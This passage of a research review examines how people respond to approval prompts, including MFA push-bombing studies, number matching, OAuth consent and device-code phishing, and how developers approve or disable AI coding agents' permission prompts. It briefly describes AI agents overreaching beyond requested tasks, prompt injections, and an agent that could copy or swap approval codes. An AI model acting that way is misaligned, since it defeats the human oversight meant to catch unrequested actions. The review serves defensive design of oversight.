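Designers can also change how formally a message is written. In *How Language Formality in Security and Privacy Interfaces Impacts Intended Compliance*, Stokes, August and colleagues (2023) collected 1,817 pieces of security and privacy text from 13 technology platforms. They asked 512 people to rate how formal samples of the text were and how likely they would be to comply. On five-point scales, each extra point of formality went with a 0.55-point rise in intended compliance.

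It's not clear that formality itself caused this, because the researchers used existing text that also differed in content. In one pair, the more formal prompt told people not to reuse an old password from the same company, while the less formal one told them not to reuse any password from another site, which is harder. At a given level of formality, text with a professional tone scored slightly lower than text with a demanding tone, and casual text scored higher. The ratings also measure what people thought they would do about account advice, and nobody checked what they did.

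Even if the effect is real, it might be harmful in an approval prompt. Following security advice means complying with the text, so the same response to an approval prompt would be to let the agent proceed. Official-sounding wording might therefore just increase approvals, much as Böhme and Köpsell's dialog got more approvals when it resembled a license agreement.

### From warnings to approval prompts

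People almost certainly habituate to agents' approval prompts too, because habituation occurs with many kinds of stimuli and these prompts are more frequent and more alike than the warnings in most of these studies. The decline that Anthropic measured within coding sessions is consistent with this. The size of the effect is much less certain. Much of the evidence on habituation to warnings comes from a single research group. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (Mack, Berens and colleagues, 2026) searched 13 publication venues and found only 24 replications of user studies from 2016 to 2025, none of which repeated the original exactly. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested risk warnings inside AI chatbots, calls for longer field trials to see whether people still pay attention after the novelty wears off.

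The high success rates of browser warnings carry over less well to approval prompts. A browser shows a phishing warning because it has detected evidence of danger, so someone who obeys every warning loses very little. Most approval prompts appear because an action belongs to a certain category, such as sending email. These actions are usually fine, so someone who refused them all couldn't use the agent. Designers also can't steer users toward the safe answer, because the software can't determine which answer is safe.

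The app permissions and the plugin dialog are closer parallels to agent approval prompts, since the same box appeared for good and bad requests and people had to read it to tell which kind they had. But the students had memorized four forbidden phrases, and people using agents have no such list. Most players of Wauters' game approved the command "npm run analyze". A prompt with a new color may get people to look at that command again without giving them any reason to refuse it.

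Attractors also need a decisive detail to highlight, such as an email's recipient or a payment's amount and account. In a long shell command, the dangerous part could be anywhere. The detail must also be trustworthy. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues chose the publisher's name because a certificate authority has to sign it, whereas a software maker can call its program anything. If an agent writes the description of its own action, highlighting a misleading description could make it more persuasive.

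## Login requests the user did not start

Push logins are the simplest version of the problem because a request is bad if the person didn't start a login. People only have to know whether they are signing in, which is easier than working out what a command would do.

How well people catch login requests they didn't start depends heavily on when the request arrives. People who aren't signing in to anything can clearly remember that they didn't start one, but people who are signing in expect a request and may mistake an attacker's for their own.

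### Requests that arrive during a real login

*Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications* (Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when an attacker who has the password signs in just after the account holder. Twenty people, mostly aged 25 to 34, each signed in to a test account 32 times. In half of these logins, their phone showed only their own request. In the other half, it showed two requests from the attacker above their own. The researchers had advised participants to check the location and internet address on each request and to deny or ignore anything that looked wrong, but hadn't told them the study was about attacks.

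Participants approved an attacker's request in 82.7% of the attacked logins. When the attacker's requests showed the same location and address as the participant's own, the figure was 98.7%. Careful reading couldn't have helped there, but participants had signed in only once, so they could have refused every request. When the details were completely different, the attack still succeeded 68.2% of the time. In ordinary logins, participants approved 98.4% of requests.

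Of the 20 participants, 19 noticed that they sometimes got several requests for one login. Only four of those 19 suspected malice. Seven thought the login system had sent the extra requests, and eight didn't know why they came. Blaming the system is a natural guess for anyone used to failed logins. In *DuoLungo* (2026), a usability study of the popular push login service Duo, 43.86% of survey respondents had experienced at least one login failure. Account holders can also easily overlook that they approved an attacker's request. That approval doesn't sign them in, so they approve the next request or try again, get in, and forget about it.

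Jubur and colleagues calculate that an attacker whose details don't match would succeed 90% of the time within two attempts and 97% within three, if every attempt were equally likely to work. That assumption is doubtful because nine of their 20 participants fell for the mismatched requests every time, while four never did. Repeating the attack on those four would probably achieve little, so the maximum success rate for a group like this may be closer to 80%.

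*Breaking Mobile Notification-based Authentication with Concurrent Attacks Outside of Mobile Devices* (Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena, 2023) studied an attack that produces no extra requests. Malicious software on a user's computer blocks their login and starts one at a different service. The user receives a single request when they expect it, but it shows the other service's name and logo. Twenty graduate students, all familiar with push logins, signed in 30 times each, and 30% of the requests named the wrong service. The students approved 82.2% of these mismatched requests.

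The students used three designs. The first had only buttons to approve or deny. In the second, students were asked to compare a code on the phone with one on the computer before approving. In the third, the phone showed several codes, and students were asked to tap the one that matched the computer. Unanswered requests count as refusals in the table, and d′ is calculated from the approval rates.

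| Design | Wrong-service requests approved | Correct requests approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny | 34 of 60 (56.7%) | 85.7% | 0.9 |
| Compare codes | 55 of 60 (91.7%) | 95.7% | 0.3 |
| Choose the matching code | 59 of 60 (98.3%) | 95.7% | −0.4 |

The students did worse with the codes, which were meant to make logins safer. The negative d′ depends on a single refusal and means only that they showed no sign of telling the requests apart. In this attack, the malicious software displays the attacker's code on the computer, so the codes match. Mahdad and colleagues suggest the extra task distracted people from the service's name. A matching code may also have persuaded them they had checked enough. Either way, asking people to check one detail can make them less likely to notice that another is wrong.

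Seven students noticed something odd about the wrong-service requests but attributed them to a system error, and they still approved 43 of the 63 they received.

Both experiments used test accounts on borrowed devices, and Jubur and colleagues told participants that their goal was to complete the login. People might take more care with their own bank accounts. But attacks made up 30 to 50% of the logins, far more than people face in ordinary life, and people are less willing to refuse requests when bad ones are rare.

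### Requests that arrive out of the blue

Jubur and colleagues assumed that someone who wasn't signing in would probably refuse or ignore a request, but they didn't test this. Data from real accounts broadly support this assumption. Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, reports in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (2022) that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. MFA, or multi-factor authentication, requires something besides a password to log in. Weinert's post doesn't describe the studies behind the figure.

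*How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* (2024), from Cisco's security research group Talos, analyzes 15,000 push attacks that Cisco's Duo cataloged between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5%. Hazel Burton of Talos told Duo in an interview that 5% of the attacks succeeded. One attack can include several requests, so the acceptance rate per request is presumably lower.

These rates are far below the 57 to 99% in the two experiments, but differences in judgment don't explain the whole gap. Participants in the laboratory had a phone in front of them and were waiting for a request. Duo's requests expired after 60 seconds, and attacks failed most often because nobody responded. Some people must have seen the request and ignored it, while others must have missed it, so the remaining 95% is not a catch rate for people who read the request. Treating silence as refusal still protected users,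 and they would lose that protection if an agent went ahead whenever they didn't answer.

The field data also probably mix requests that arrived during a real login with requests that didn't, because attacks in the United States peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people sign in for the day. A breakdown of acceptance by hour would help show whether people accept more requests at that time, but Cisco Talos doesn't provide one.

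Even a 5% success rate is useful to an attacker with many targets. If each of 100 employees has an independent 5% chance of accepting, there is an over 99% chance that at least one will. In the first quarter of 2024, a user accepting a fraudulent request was the underlying cause of 25% of the incidents that Talos responded to. That figure covers only organizations that already needed help, so it is weak evidence of how often people accept.

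IT Brew's *Push notification attacks are up (but so is MFA adoption)* cites a Microsoft count of about 6,000 push-bombing attempts a day between June 2022 and July 2023, but gives no success rate. Newer figures cover login attacks more broadly. *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft* (Harris, 2025) reports that identity attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025 and that 97% of them tried to guess passwords. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) says that MFA can block more than 99% of identity attacks. That figure doesn't measure how often people refuse bad requests, because where a login needs a password first, an attacker who never guesses it never triggers a request.

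### Fatigue, confusion and habit

The best-known push-bombing case fits the idea that attackers wear people down. Uber said in September 2022 that an attacker with a contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. The contractor didn't approve the first requests but eventually accepted one. The person who claimed responsibility said they had sent requests for over an hour, then messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as Uber's IT staff, and said that accepting would make the requests stop. If that account is right, the contractor accepted because of the false explanation as well as the repeated requests.

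In the successful attacks in Duo's data, most users who accepted had received between one and five requests, and very few had received 20 to 50. Fatigue is unlikely to explain why someone accepted after a single request.

These numbers don't rule out fatigue, though, because they also depend on how many requests attackers chose to send. Suppose 10,000 people get three requests each and have a 1% chance of accepting each one, while another 100 people get 40 requests each and 60 of them accept. About 300 people in the large group accept, so five in six acceptances come after three requests or fewer, even though people in the small group are 20 times as likely to accept. To measure fatigue, researchers would need the acceptance rate for the first request, the second and so on, among everyone who received that request.

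Still, fatigue isn't necessary to explain early acceptances. If Weinert's 1% applied equally to every request, about 4.9% of people would accept at least one of five requests, close to the 5% in Duo's data. Many of these people could have accepted because they happened to be logging in when the request arrived. If someone signs in once at a random moment between 8 and 9 a.m., a request that lasts a minute has a one in 60 chance of overlapping with that login. Multiplying this by the 68% success rate in Jubur and colleagues' experiment gives about 1.1%, close to Weinert's 1%. The match is partly luck, since the figures come from different people and systems, but confusion alone could produce acceptance rates of this size.

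*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that people may approve unsolicited login requests by accident, to stop the notifications, or because they assume one of the requests is legitimate. Only approving to stop the notifications clearly requires repeated requests.

Habituation is another possible cause. Someone who has approved hundreds of their own logins may approve an attacker's first request by reflex. *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022) studied messages that tell people about a login to their account. More than 95% of participants expected services to send them, but over 90% didn't want one for every login, and 15% explicitly expressed fatigue. The researchers warn that notifications about harmless logins can lead people to treat all of them as unimportant. "Fatigue" can therefore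 mean annoyance at a burst of requests or indifference built up over years. Capping the number of requests an attacker can send would help only with the annoyance.

### From comparing codes to entering them

A code can help people identify their own login if the attacker doesn't control their computer. For a genuine request, the login page and the phone show the same code, while an attacker's request has a different one. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, had 65 people sign in 24 times each, half on a computer and half on the phone itself. The codes didn't match in half of the logins.

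Participants approved 97.1% of the requests with matching codes and 49.6% of those without. Neither the length of the code (four or six characters) nor the device people used reliably changed how often the attacks succeeded. Participants told the two kinds of request apart better than chance, with a d′ of about 1.9. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu describe the detection rate as close to chance, but someone who was guessing would have refused half of the legitimate requests too. Most likely, people could easily spot a mismatch when they looked but often didn't look, since only 41.5% said they always checked the code.

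NIST, the US standards agency, no longer accepts login approvals that rely on the user to compare codes. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (current version July 2025), notes that people may approve without comparing the codes. It requires the user to transfer a secret between the login session and the phone instead. Picking a code from a list doesn't count, because the user may guess correctly.

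Number matching meets the requirement to transfer a secret. Suppose the login page shows the number 47. The phone asks for a number without displaying it, the user types 47, and the service approves the login session that produced that number. If an attacker started the session, the number is on the attacker's screen. The account holder doesn't know what to enter, so they can't approve the request by reflex or just to silence their phone. A guess at a two-digit number has about a one in 100 chance of being right. The NIST standard calls for at least six digits, while Microsoft's version had two when Weinert described it.

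Number matching should also help when the attacker signs in at the same moment as the user. Say the user's login page shows 47 and the attacker's shows 82. If the user opens the attacker's request by mistake and types 47, the attacker's login fails, even though the user hasn't noticed anything wrong. The user only has to copy a number from the right screen because the service checks the match, whereas code-comparison prompts rely on the user to check it.

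The published evidence from real use is limited. Weinert writes that number matching and additional context, which shows the location of the login and the app involved, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies of live customer environments. He gives no counts and doesn't separate the effects of the two features, and Microsoft sells the product. The way number matching works is a stronger reason to believe that it stops blind approvals. Microsoft later made it standard for people who use push notifications in its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

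### What number matching does not stop

An attacker can tell the victim the number. If the Uber attacker was already messaging the contractor, one more message containing the number would have been enough. Weinert says users shouldn't accept a number sent to them this way, but this advice again relies on their judgment.

A fake login page can pass on the number automatically. Cisco Talos describes Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that places a server between the victim and the real site. The server relays what the victim enters and, once they approve the login, captures the session cookie, a small file that keeps them signed in. The attacker can then use the account without another approval. With number matching, such a server could show the victim the genuine number, which they would enter because they were trying to log in. Device-code phishing exploits a similar weakness by getting the victim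 to enter the attacker's code on a genuine login page.

Malicious software on the user's computer can also replace the number on the screen. The students in Mahdad and colleagues' study chose codes from a list instead of typing them, but typing would probably not have protected them either, since they would have copied whatever number the computer displayed.

In all of these attacks, the user enters a correct number for a session they don't understand, so CISA recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organizations that can't yet adopt phishing-resistant logins. With a security key, for example, the browser and the key tie the login to the real site's address, so a fake page can't reuse the response and the user no longer has to recognize the right site.

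### Tying an agent's request to the person who started the task

Number matching suggests that approving an agent's action should require something only the person who started the task would have. When a user gives an agent a job, the app could display a number in that job's window and require it for any later approval on the user's phone. If an attacker or a colleague had started the job, the user wouldn't have the number and couldn't approve the request by reflex. This might have helped with the trading agent whose attacker queued instructions through its dashboard, if the owner had been required to approve transfers on a separate device.

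The agent must not be able to read or enter the number. Otherwise, an agent that controls the user's browser could copy the number or show the user a different one, much as the malware did in Mahdad and colleagues' attack.

A more serious limitation is that overreach and many prompt injections occur during tasks the user started, so the user has the number and will enter it. Like the students in Mahdad and colleagues' study, these users get a request when they expect one, but with one important detail wrong. The high acceptance rates during real logins are therefore more relevant to these cases than the 1 to 5% from field data. Adding a number could even do harm if users took a successful match as proof that the action was safe.

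In these cases, the app could ask the user to supply a detail of the action. Before a payment, it might ask whom they meant to pay and how much, then compare the answers with the transaction the agent had prepared. Someone who had asked for a $35 ride could answer, but would have no answer ready for a lounge pass they had never requested. The prompt would have to hide these details until the user had answered, because copying a detail shows only that someone has read it. Some of Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' participants retyped a fake publisher's name and installed its plugin anyway. Recalling a detail shows that the user had it in mind before the agent asked. Answering such questions would take too much effort for every file edit, but it could be reasonable for payments and permanent deletions.

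Neither method works as well for agents such as Dots that propose tasks themselves. The early tester who had forgotten to send an invoice had no task number or amount in mind, yet the proposal was good. A user could still check such a proposal against an independent source, for instance by entering a supplier's account number from an old bank statement. A fake bill would pass this check if the user copied the number from the email that prompted the proposal.

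## Studies of OAuth consent screens

Someone who gets a login request they didn't start can refuse it without reading the details. But an OAuth consent screen usually appears because the person has just clicked a button in an app, so they have to judge whether the permissions on the screen suit the job. People who connect an email or calendar account to an AI agent typically face the same decision, and their answer limits what the agent can later do with that account.

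Researchers have measured whether people look at the permissions an app requests, understand them, change their decision because of them and remember them later. People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Most of the studies are about logging in to websites and apps with a Facebook or Google account.

### Looking at the permissions

*My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* (Egelman, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment on Facebook's login service that varied how trustworthy each website was, how much data it requested and the layout of the consent screen. None of these had an observable effect on participants' decisions, probably because participants didn't read the screen. Even so, 15% refused to log in through Facebook, citing privacy, and an exit survey found that 88% broadly understood what data the websites would collect.

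Egelman's explanation is that people already knew these screens. That knowledge is enough for them to decide whether to log in through Facebook in general, but not to notice when one website requests more than the others.

*Preserving Privacy* (Furman and Theofanos, 2014), a NIST study, tracked people's eyes as they used a social media account to log in to another website. Changing the format of the consent message didn't change whether people continued, and those who continued had read some of the words. *Look Before You Authorize* (Javed and Shehab, 2017) reports that one of the formats displayed the actual information the person would share. People took longer to read it but made the same choice.

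Javed and Shehab then tested the effect of making people look at the permissions. Their browser extension disabled the buttons on Facebook's consent screen until an eye tracker had recorded about three seconds of looking at the permissions. The 60 participants thought they were evaluating an eye-controlled browser. Each was offered three apps, the last of which requested their Social Security number, which no real Facebook app does. One comparison group saw the ordinary screen, and another had to wait three seconds before the buttons worked.

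| | Ordinary screen | Three-second wait | Forced look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average fixations on the permissions | 14 | 33 | 38 |
| Permissions correctly identified afterward | 30% | 27% | 67% |
| People who refused the Social Security request | 0 | 0 | 3 |

People who had to wait looked at the text almost as much as the forced-look group, but they could identify no more of it than people who saw the ordinary screen. The delay alone seems not to have motivated them to read the text.

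Forcing people to look helped them notice the permissions. It had much less effect on refusals, and the difference between zero and three wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most participants said afterward that they had noticed the Social Security request and found it strange. The researchers had told them they could decline, but they allowed it because they were in a laboratory and trusted the experimenter, or because they thought the app wouldn't work otherwise.

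A second experiment with 45 other people gave a similar result. Each answered 30 consent screens in a row, and the last ten requested a Social Security number. The forced-look group identified 90% of the permissions, compared with 60% for people with ordinary screens. The forced-look group refused 32% of the Social Security requests and the ordinary-screen group refused 20%, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of 15.

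These experiments come closest to measuring a catch rate for consent screens, since everyone would agree the request was bad. The laboratory setting probably lowered the rate. But many participants noticed the problem and still clicked Allow, so a better display wouldn't have been enough.

### Understanding what a permission allows

Researchers can separate understanding from attention by quizzing people about a screen they have been told to study. For *I'm Allowing What?* (2010), Tam, Reeder and Schechter showed 33 Facebook users the permissions of a fictional app in 17 designs, including paragraphs, outlines, tables and icons. In some trials, the list disappeared after two to eight seconds, and participants then said whether it had included a particular permission. The researchers chose these durations so that participants would be right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

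The design made surprisingly little difference to what people took in. They did somewhat better when the list grouped permissions by action, such as everything the app could change, than when it grouped them by type of data. Participants overwhelmingly preferred icons and pictures, though people can like a design without learning more from it. They found a specific permission fastest with icons, which would be useful to someone who already has a particular worry.

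Wording may matter more than layout. Robinson and Bonneau (2014), in *Cognitive Disconnect*, surveyed 600 people about Facebook's login screens. Roughly half saw a list of the information a website could read, and the others saw a message about what it could post. Both groups then picked from a list what they thought the website could do.

People correctly identified the reading permissions 79.7% of the time. For decoy permissions, which the website hadn't requested, they recognized 82% of the time that the website wouldn't get them. For posting, they identified only 25.9% of the real permissions. The message read only that the website would like to "post to Facebook for you", but clicking OK granted eight permissions. Most people (56%) realized the website could publish content to their wall, but only 9% realized it could add and modify photos, and 6% that it could create and modify notes.

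Facebook granted all eight permissions even if a website had requested only one. When Robinson and Bonneau reported this, Facebook replied that the broader permissions were easier for users to understand. The survey suggests they were not, although it doesn't prove that a detailed list would have worked better. The researchers acknowledge that posting permissions might be harder to understand in any form.

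People also interpreted the vague message according to what they knew about the website. In a further survey, in which the sites' permissions were identical, 22% thought that the photo-sharing site Flickr could add and modify photos, compared with 9% for an invented site with a general description. A quarter thought that TripAdvisor could publish their location, compared with 13% for the invented site. People seem to assume that an app will do what suits its purpose, which is reasonable if the app is well behaved but doesn't protect them if it overreaches.

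Specific wording can mislead too. Robinson and Bonneau asked another 100 people which photo albums a website could see if they gave it access to their photos. Most understood that the website could see photos but didn't realize that this included albums they had marked as private.

### When information changes the decision

Two experiments found that changing the consent screen can change what people decide. Wang, Grossklags and Xu, in *An Online Experiment of Privacy Authorization Dialogues for Social Applications*, had 250 people visit the installation page of a Facebook app from their own accounts. A browser extension replaced Facebook's consent screen with one of four new designs or left the original in place. The original offered only "Allow" and "Don't Allow", while all the new designs had checkboxes for turning off individual permissions. Some also let people choose who could see their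 activity in the app, put red symbols beside sensitive items such as their email address and birthday, or did both.

| Consent screen | Allowed the app (of 50) | Information released by those who allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's original | 42 | 100% |
| Checkboxes | 37 | 79% |
| Checkboxes and activity setting | 39 | 71% |
| Checkboxes and red symbols | 30 | 76% |
| Checkboxes, activity setting and red symbols | 30 | 71% |

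Wang and colleagues expected checkboxes to make more people accept the app, since people could keep it and turn off whatever they disliked. Acceptance didn't rise, but those who accepted the app released less information.

People who saw red symbols refused outright more often. The published significance tests overstate the evidence because they treat the comparison group's acceptance rate as exact, when it too came from only 50 people. In an ordinary two-group test, either design with symbols still differs clearly from Facebook's original (p about 0.007). When the groups are combined, 60 of 100 people who saw symbols allowed the app, compared with 76 of 100 who saw checkboxes without symbols (p about 0.015).

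Everyone saw the same app, so the experiment can't show whether the symbols would help people tell a good app from a bad one. The symbols may have made people more cautious about sensitive items in particular. Among people who installed the app, adding symbols to the checkboxes reduced the release of sensitive items from 81% to 70%, while the release of all information fell only from 79% to 76%.

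In the other experiment, reported in *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions*, Morkonda, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2023) showed 200 people a screenshot of a real login page from one of four websites and asked which login option they would choose. The participants then saw what the website would request through Google, Facebook and Apple, and chose again. Fifty-six people changed their answer, 48 of them to a more private option. The shift was statistically significant for two of the websites, the *New York Times* and the shopping site Rakuten.

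| Login option | *New York Times*, before | After | Rakuten, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google or Facebook | 24 | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Apple, with real name and email | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Email address and password | 23 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Apple, with name and email hidden | Not offered | 14 | Not offered | 9 |

Part of the change came from a new option. Apple lets people log in under another name and a substitute email address, but the survey listed this choice only the second time. At the *New York Times*, every other option lost users and the new one gained 14, so this result is weak evidence of how people respond to permissions alone.

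The Rakuten result is more informative. Logging in to Rakuten through Google would have given the website access to the person's email messages. Of the 50 participants, 25 chose Google at first, but only 10 did after seeing the permissions. Some of the others switched to the new Apple option, but use of an ordinary email address and password also rose. The study had no group that answered twice without seeing the permissions, so some people may have switched because being asked again suggested that they should.

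### Why people click Allow anyway

These results seem to conflict with those of Egelman and of Furman and Theofanos, who found that the display made no difference. The findings probably differ because people in the experiments had different reasons to read and different alternatives. The fact that a new layout repeats the same information does not fully explain the conflict, because Egelman also varied how much data the websites requested.

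A consent screen normally appears after someone has decided to use an app. Robinson and Bonneau interpret Egelman's experiment as showing that people choose whether to log in through Facebook before they see the permissions. Refusing at that point usually means giving up the app or going back to create a separate account, and neither appeals to someone who came to play a game or read an article.

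Morkonda and colleagues removed most of these obstacles. Their participants saw the permissions before choosing and could switch to another option that led to the same website. Switching took no effort because they were only looking at screenshots. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment could refuse the app and still finish the study and get paid. They also spent an average of 28 seconds on the unfamiliar screens, compared with nine on Facebook's original, so they were much more likely to have read the unfamiliar ones.

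No experiment has separately varied the information, its timing and what people lose by refusing, so their relative importance is unclear. Together, though, the studies suggest that information about permissions affects decisions when people read it in time and have another way to get what they want. Without an acceptable alternative, people may allow a strange permission even when they notice it, as most of Javed and Shehab's participants did.

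Surveys that leave out the user's goal can make people look more cautious than they are. *OAuthHub* (2026), which presents a system for giving apps narrower access to data, surveyed people about requests from Zoom, Uber and the note-taking app Notability. Between 91% and 97% understood that the usual permissions would give the app full access to the personal data in question. Over 40% leaned toward refusing, compared with the 15% who actually refused in Egelman's laboratory study. People were less inclined to refuse the narrower requests, which again suggests that many of them objected to the excess access rather than to the app.

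The familiar provider also makes the request seem safer to some people. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 people about apps they had connected to Google. A few said Google's involvement had reassured them. One wrote, "It must be okay since it partnered with Google." Another generally trusted anything that led to Google's login page.

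Users have some reason to trust an app when Google's or Facebook's name is at the top of its consent screen, although the name only identifies who runs the page. Morkonda and colleagues describe how both companies review apps that request sensitive data, and Google requires a security assessment before an app can use its most restricted permissions. But the companies can't tell from reviewing an app whether a particular user needs it or who persuaded them to install it.

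### Permissions people forget

A permission can outlast the task it was granted for. Someone who granted too much access can limit the damage by revoking it, if they remember it exists.

To check people's memories against their Google accounts, Balash and colleagues ran a second survey in which 214 of the original participants installed a browser extension that read Google's list of connected apps. Of the 95 who had earlier said they hadn't given any app access to their Google account, or weren't sure, 52 had at least one connected app. These figures exclude services where people only used Google to sign in.

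The survey then showed people their newest connected app, their oldest and one chosen at random. Of the 143 people who had a connected app, a third couldn't recall authorizing at least one of the apps they saw, and nearly half hadn't known that at least one of them could access their account.

People remembered their newest app slightly less often (74%) than their oldest (81%), though the difference could be due to chance. If memories had faded with time, the newest app should have been the easiest to recall. People may never have noticed many of these permissions, which would fit the evidence that they barely read the consent screen. Another possible reason is that people keep old apps because they use them, and about half had used their oldest app within the past week.

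The apps had been connected for 285 days on average, with a median of 142 days and a maximum of nearly seven years. These figures cover every app still connected, including those in regular use, so they don't measure how long unused permissions last. They also count only the time up to the survey, and most of the permissions presumably continued after it.

Some people wrongly assumed that deleting an app from their phone would end its access to their account. Few would have found out by checking, because about four in five said they rarely or never reviewed their connected apps. After seeing the list, 95% said they wanted a reminder at least once a year. It's easy to agree to a reminder in a survey, though, and people might start to dismiss it if it kept recurring. Balash and colleagues also suggest revoking access automatically after a period of disuse, which would work even for people who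 had forgotten the app.

### Consent phishing and device-code phishing

In consent phishing, an attacker registers an app with a provider such as Google or Microsoft, gives it a plausible name and sends people a link to the provider's genuine consent page. If someone clicks Allow, the provider issues an access token to the attacker's app.

Number matching and security keys don't stop someone from granting access to a malicious app, because they protect the login, and here the real account holder has logged in to the real service. Changing the password afterward may not cancel the app's token, so the victim may have to remove the app from their list of connected apps. If they never check that list, the attacker could keep access for months.

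Device-code phishing exploits a login method for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as televisions. Normally, the television displays a short code. The owner enters it on the provider's login page using a phone or computer and approves the login, and the television receives a token. An attacker instead starts this process on their own machine and sends the code to the victim, perhaps disguised as a meeting code. The victim enters it on the provider's genuine page, and the attacker receives the token.

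The code ties the approval to one session, but that session belongs to the attacker. The victim has no television or other device in front of them showing a code they could compare. If they believe the story about the meeting, they expect to enter a code.

Some consent phishing can be detected from the consent screen itself. *ScamWorld* (2026), a set of simulated scams for testing AI agents that browse the web, includes screens that request more access than the task needs. A careful reader could catch these by comparing the permissions with the task. But an attacker can also choose a cover story that fits the permissions. People would expect a calendar assistant to request access to their calendar and an email organizer to request access to their mail, so a fake version of either can list its permissions accurately. The only sign of phishing is then how the person was led to the screen.

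The best clue is therefore in the message, phone call or website that led to the page. A person would have to ask whether they had meant to connect an app, or whether the code came from their own device. Many participants in Javed and Shehab's study allowed a request they found strange because they trusted the person who had sent them to the page. The researchers reasonably treated this as a limitation of the laboratory setting, but an attacker posing as a colleague or technical support relies on the same kind of trust.

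Counts of real attacks aren't enough to work out how often people catch these requests. A security company or the police may know how many phishing messages attackers sent or how many accounts they got into, but a catch rate also requires the number of people who reached the consent page and refused. Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 messages, 100 people open the link and reach the consent page, and 50 of them grant access. The catch rate is 50%, but counting everyone who was sent a message would put it at 99.5%.

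Organizations can avoid relying on the user's decision by requiring an administrator to approve new apps and by turning off device-code logins for staff who don't need them. An administrator isn't trying to join a meeting or play a game, so they lose little by refusing. They may still approve a bad app if its name and permissions look ordinary, and they know even less than the user about where the link came from.

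## Usage logs, interviews and incident reports from agents in use

A company can count how often users click Allow on an agent's requests, but it seldom knows which requests they should have refused. Interviews and public incident reports reveal more about what went wrong, but only when somebody noticed the problem. None of these sources shows what share of unrequested plans people catch. They do show how people treat approval prompts in their own work, including how often they turn the prompts off.

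### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, when Anthropic made automated review the default, the figure was 97%. Users rejected plans much more often, at a rate of 39%.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show whether users are inattentive. Out of 1,000 prompts, users refuse 30. If ten of the 1,000 were bad, the refusals could include all ten or none. If 100 were bad, users caught at most 30% of them. But Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts deserved a refusal. Its experiment with paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command.

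Between March and August, the share of approval prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions. Standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt should have raised this share, since they remove prompts users would have approved anyway. The two articles may also have used different counting methods.

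Some of the 39% is probably evidence that people read plans, but a user can also reject a plan because they prefer another method, want fewer files changed or have thought of something else. They lose little by doing so, since the agent hasn't started work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Of these, 54% cited a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% cited changes beyond what they had requested. Either could lead someone to reject a plan, but only the second is about unrequested actions. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment changed good plans as well as flawed ones. To learn how often plan review catches unrequested steps, Anthropic would have to record what was wrong with the rejected plans and also check the accepted ones.

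### Rules and modes that remove the prompt

Many agent actions run without anyone being asked to approve them. Claude Code users can write standing rules that allow certain shell commands without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so these rules permit nearly as much as allowing every command. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

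At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. The approval rate excludes actions that these users let run without a prompt. An unrequested action covered by a broad rule will run even if users carefully read every prompt they still get.

Experienced users skip approval prompts more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, where a turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have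 moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users notice more problems, though they may. Users who turn off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who left.

Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Both groups could include unrequested actions, but the classification didn't count those separately. Watching the agent won't always prevent such actions, because a command can delete a folder before anyone has time to react.

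### Objections that come after the action

Developers object far more often after the agent has finished than while it is working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after 45.7% of prompts, their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, so these users were still checking the results to some extent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

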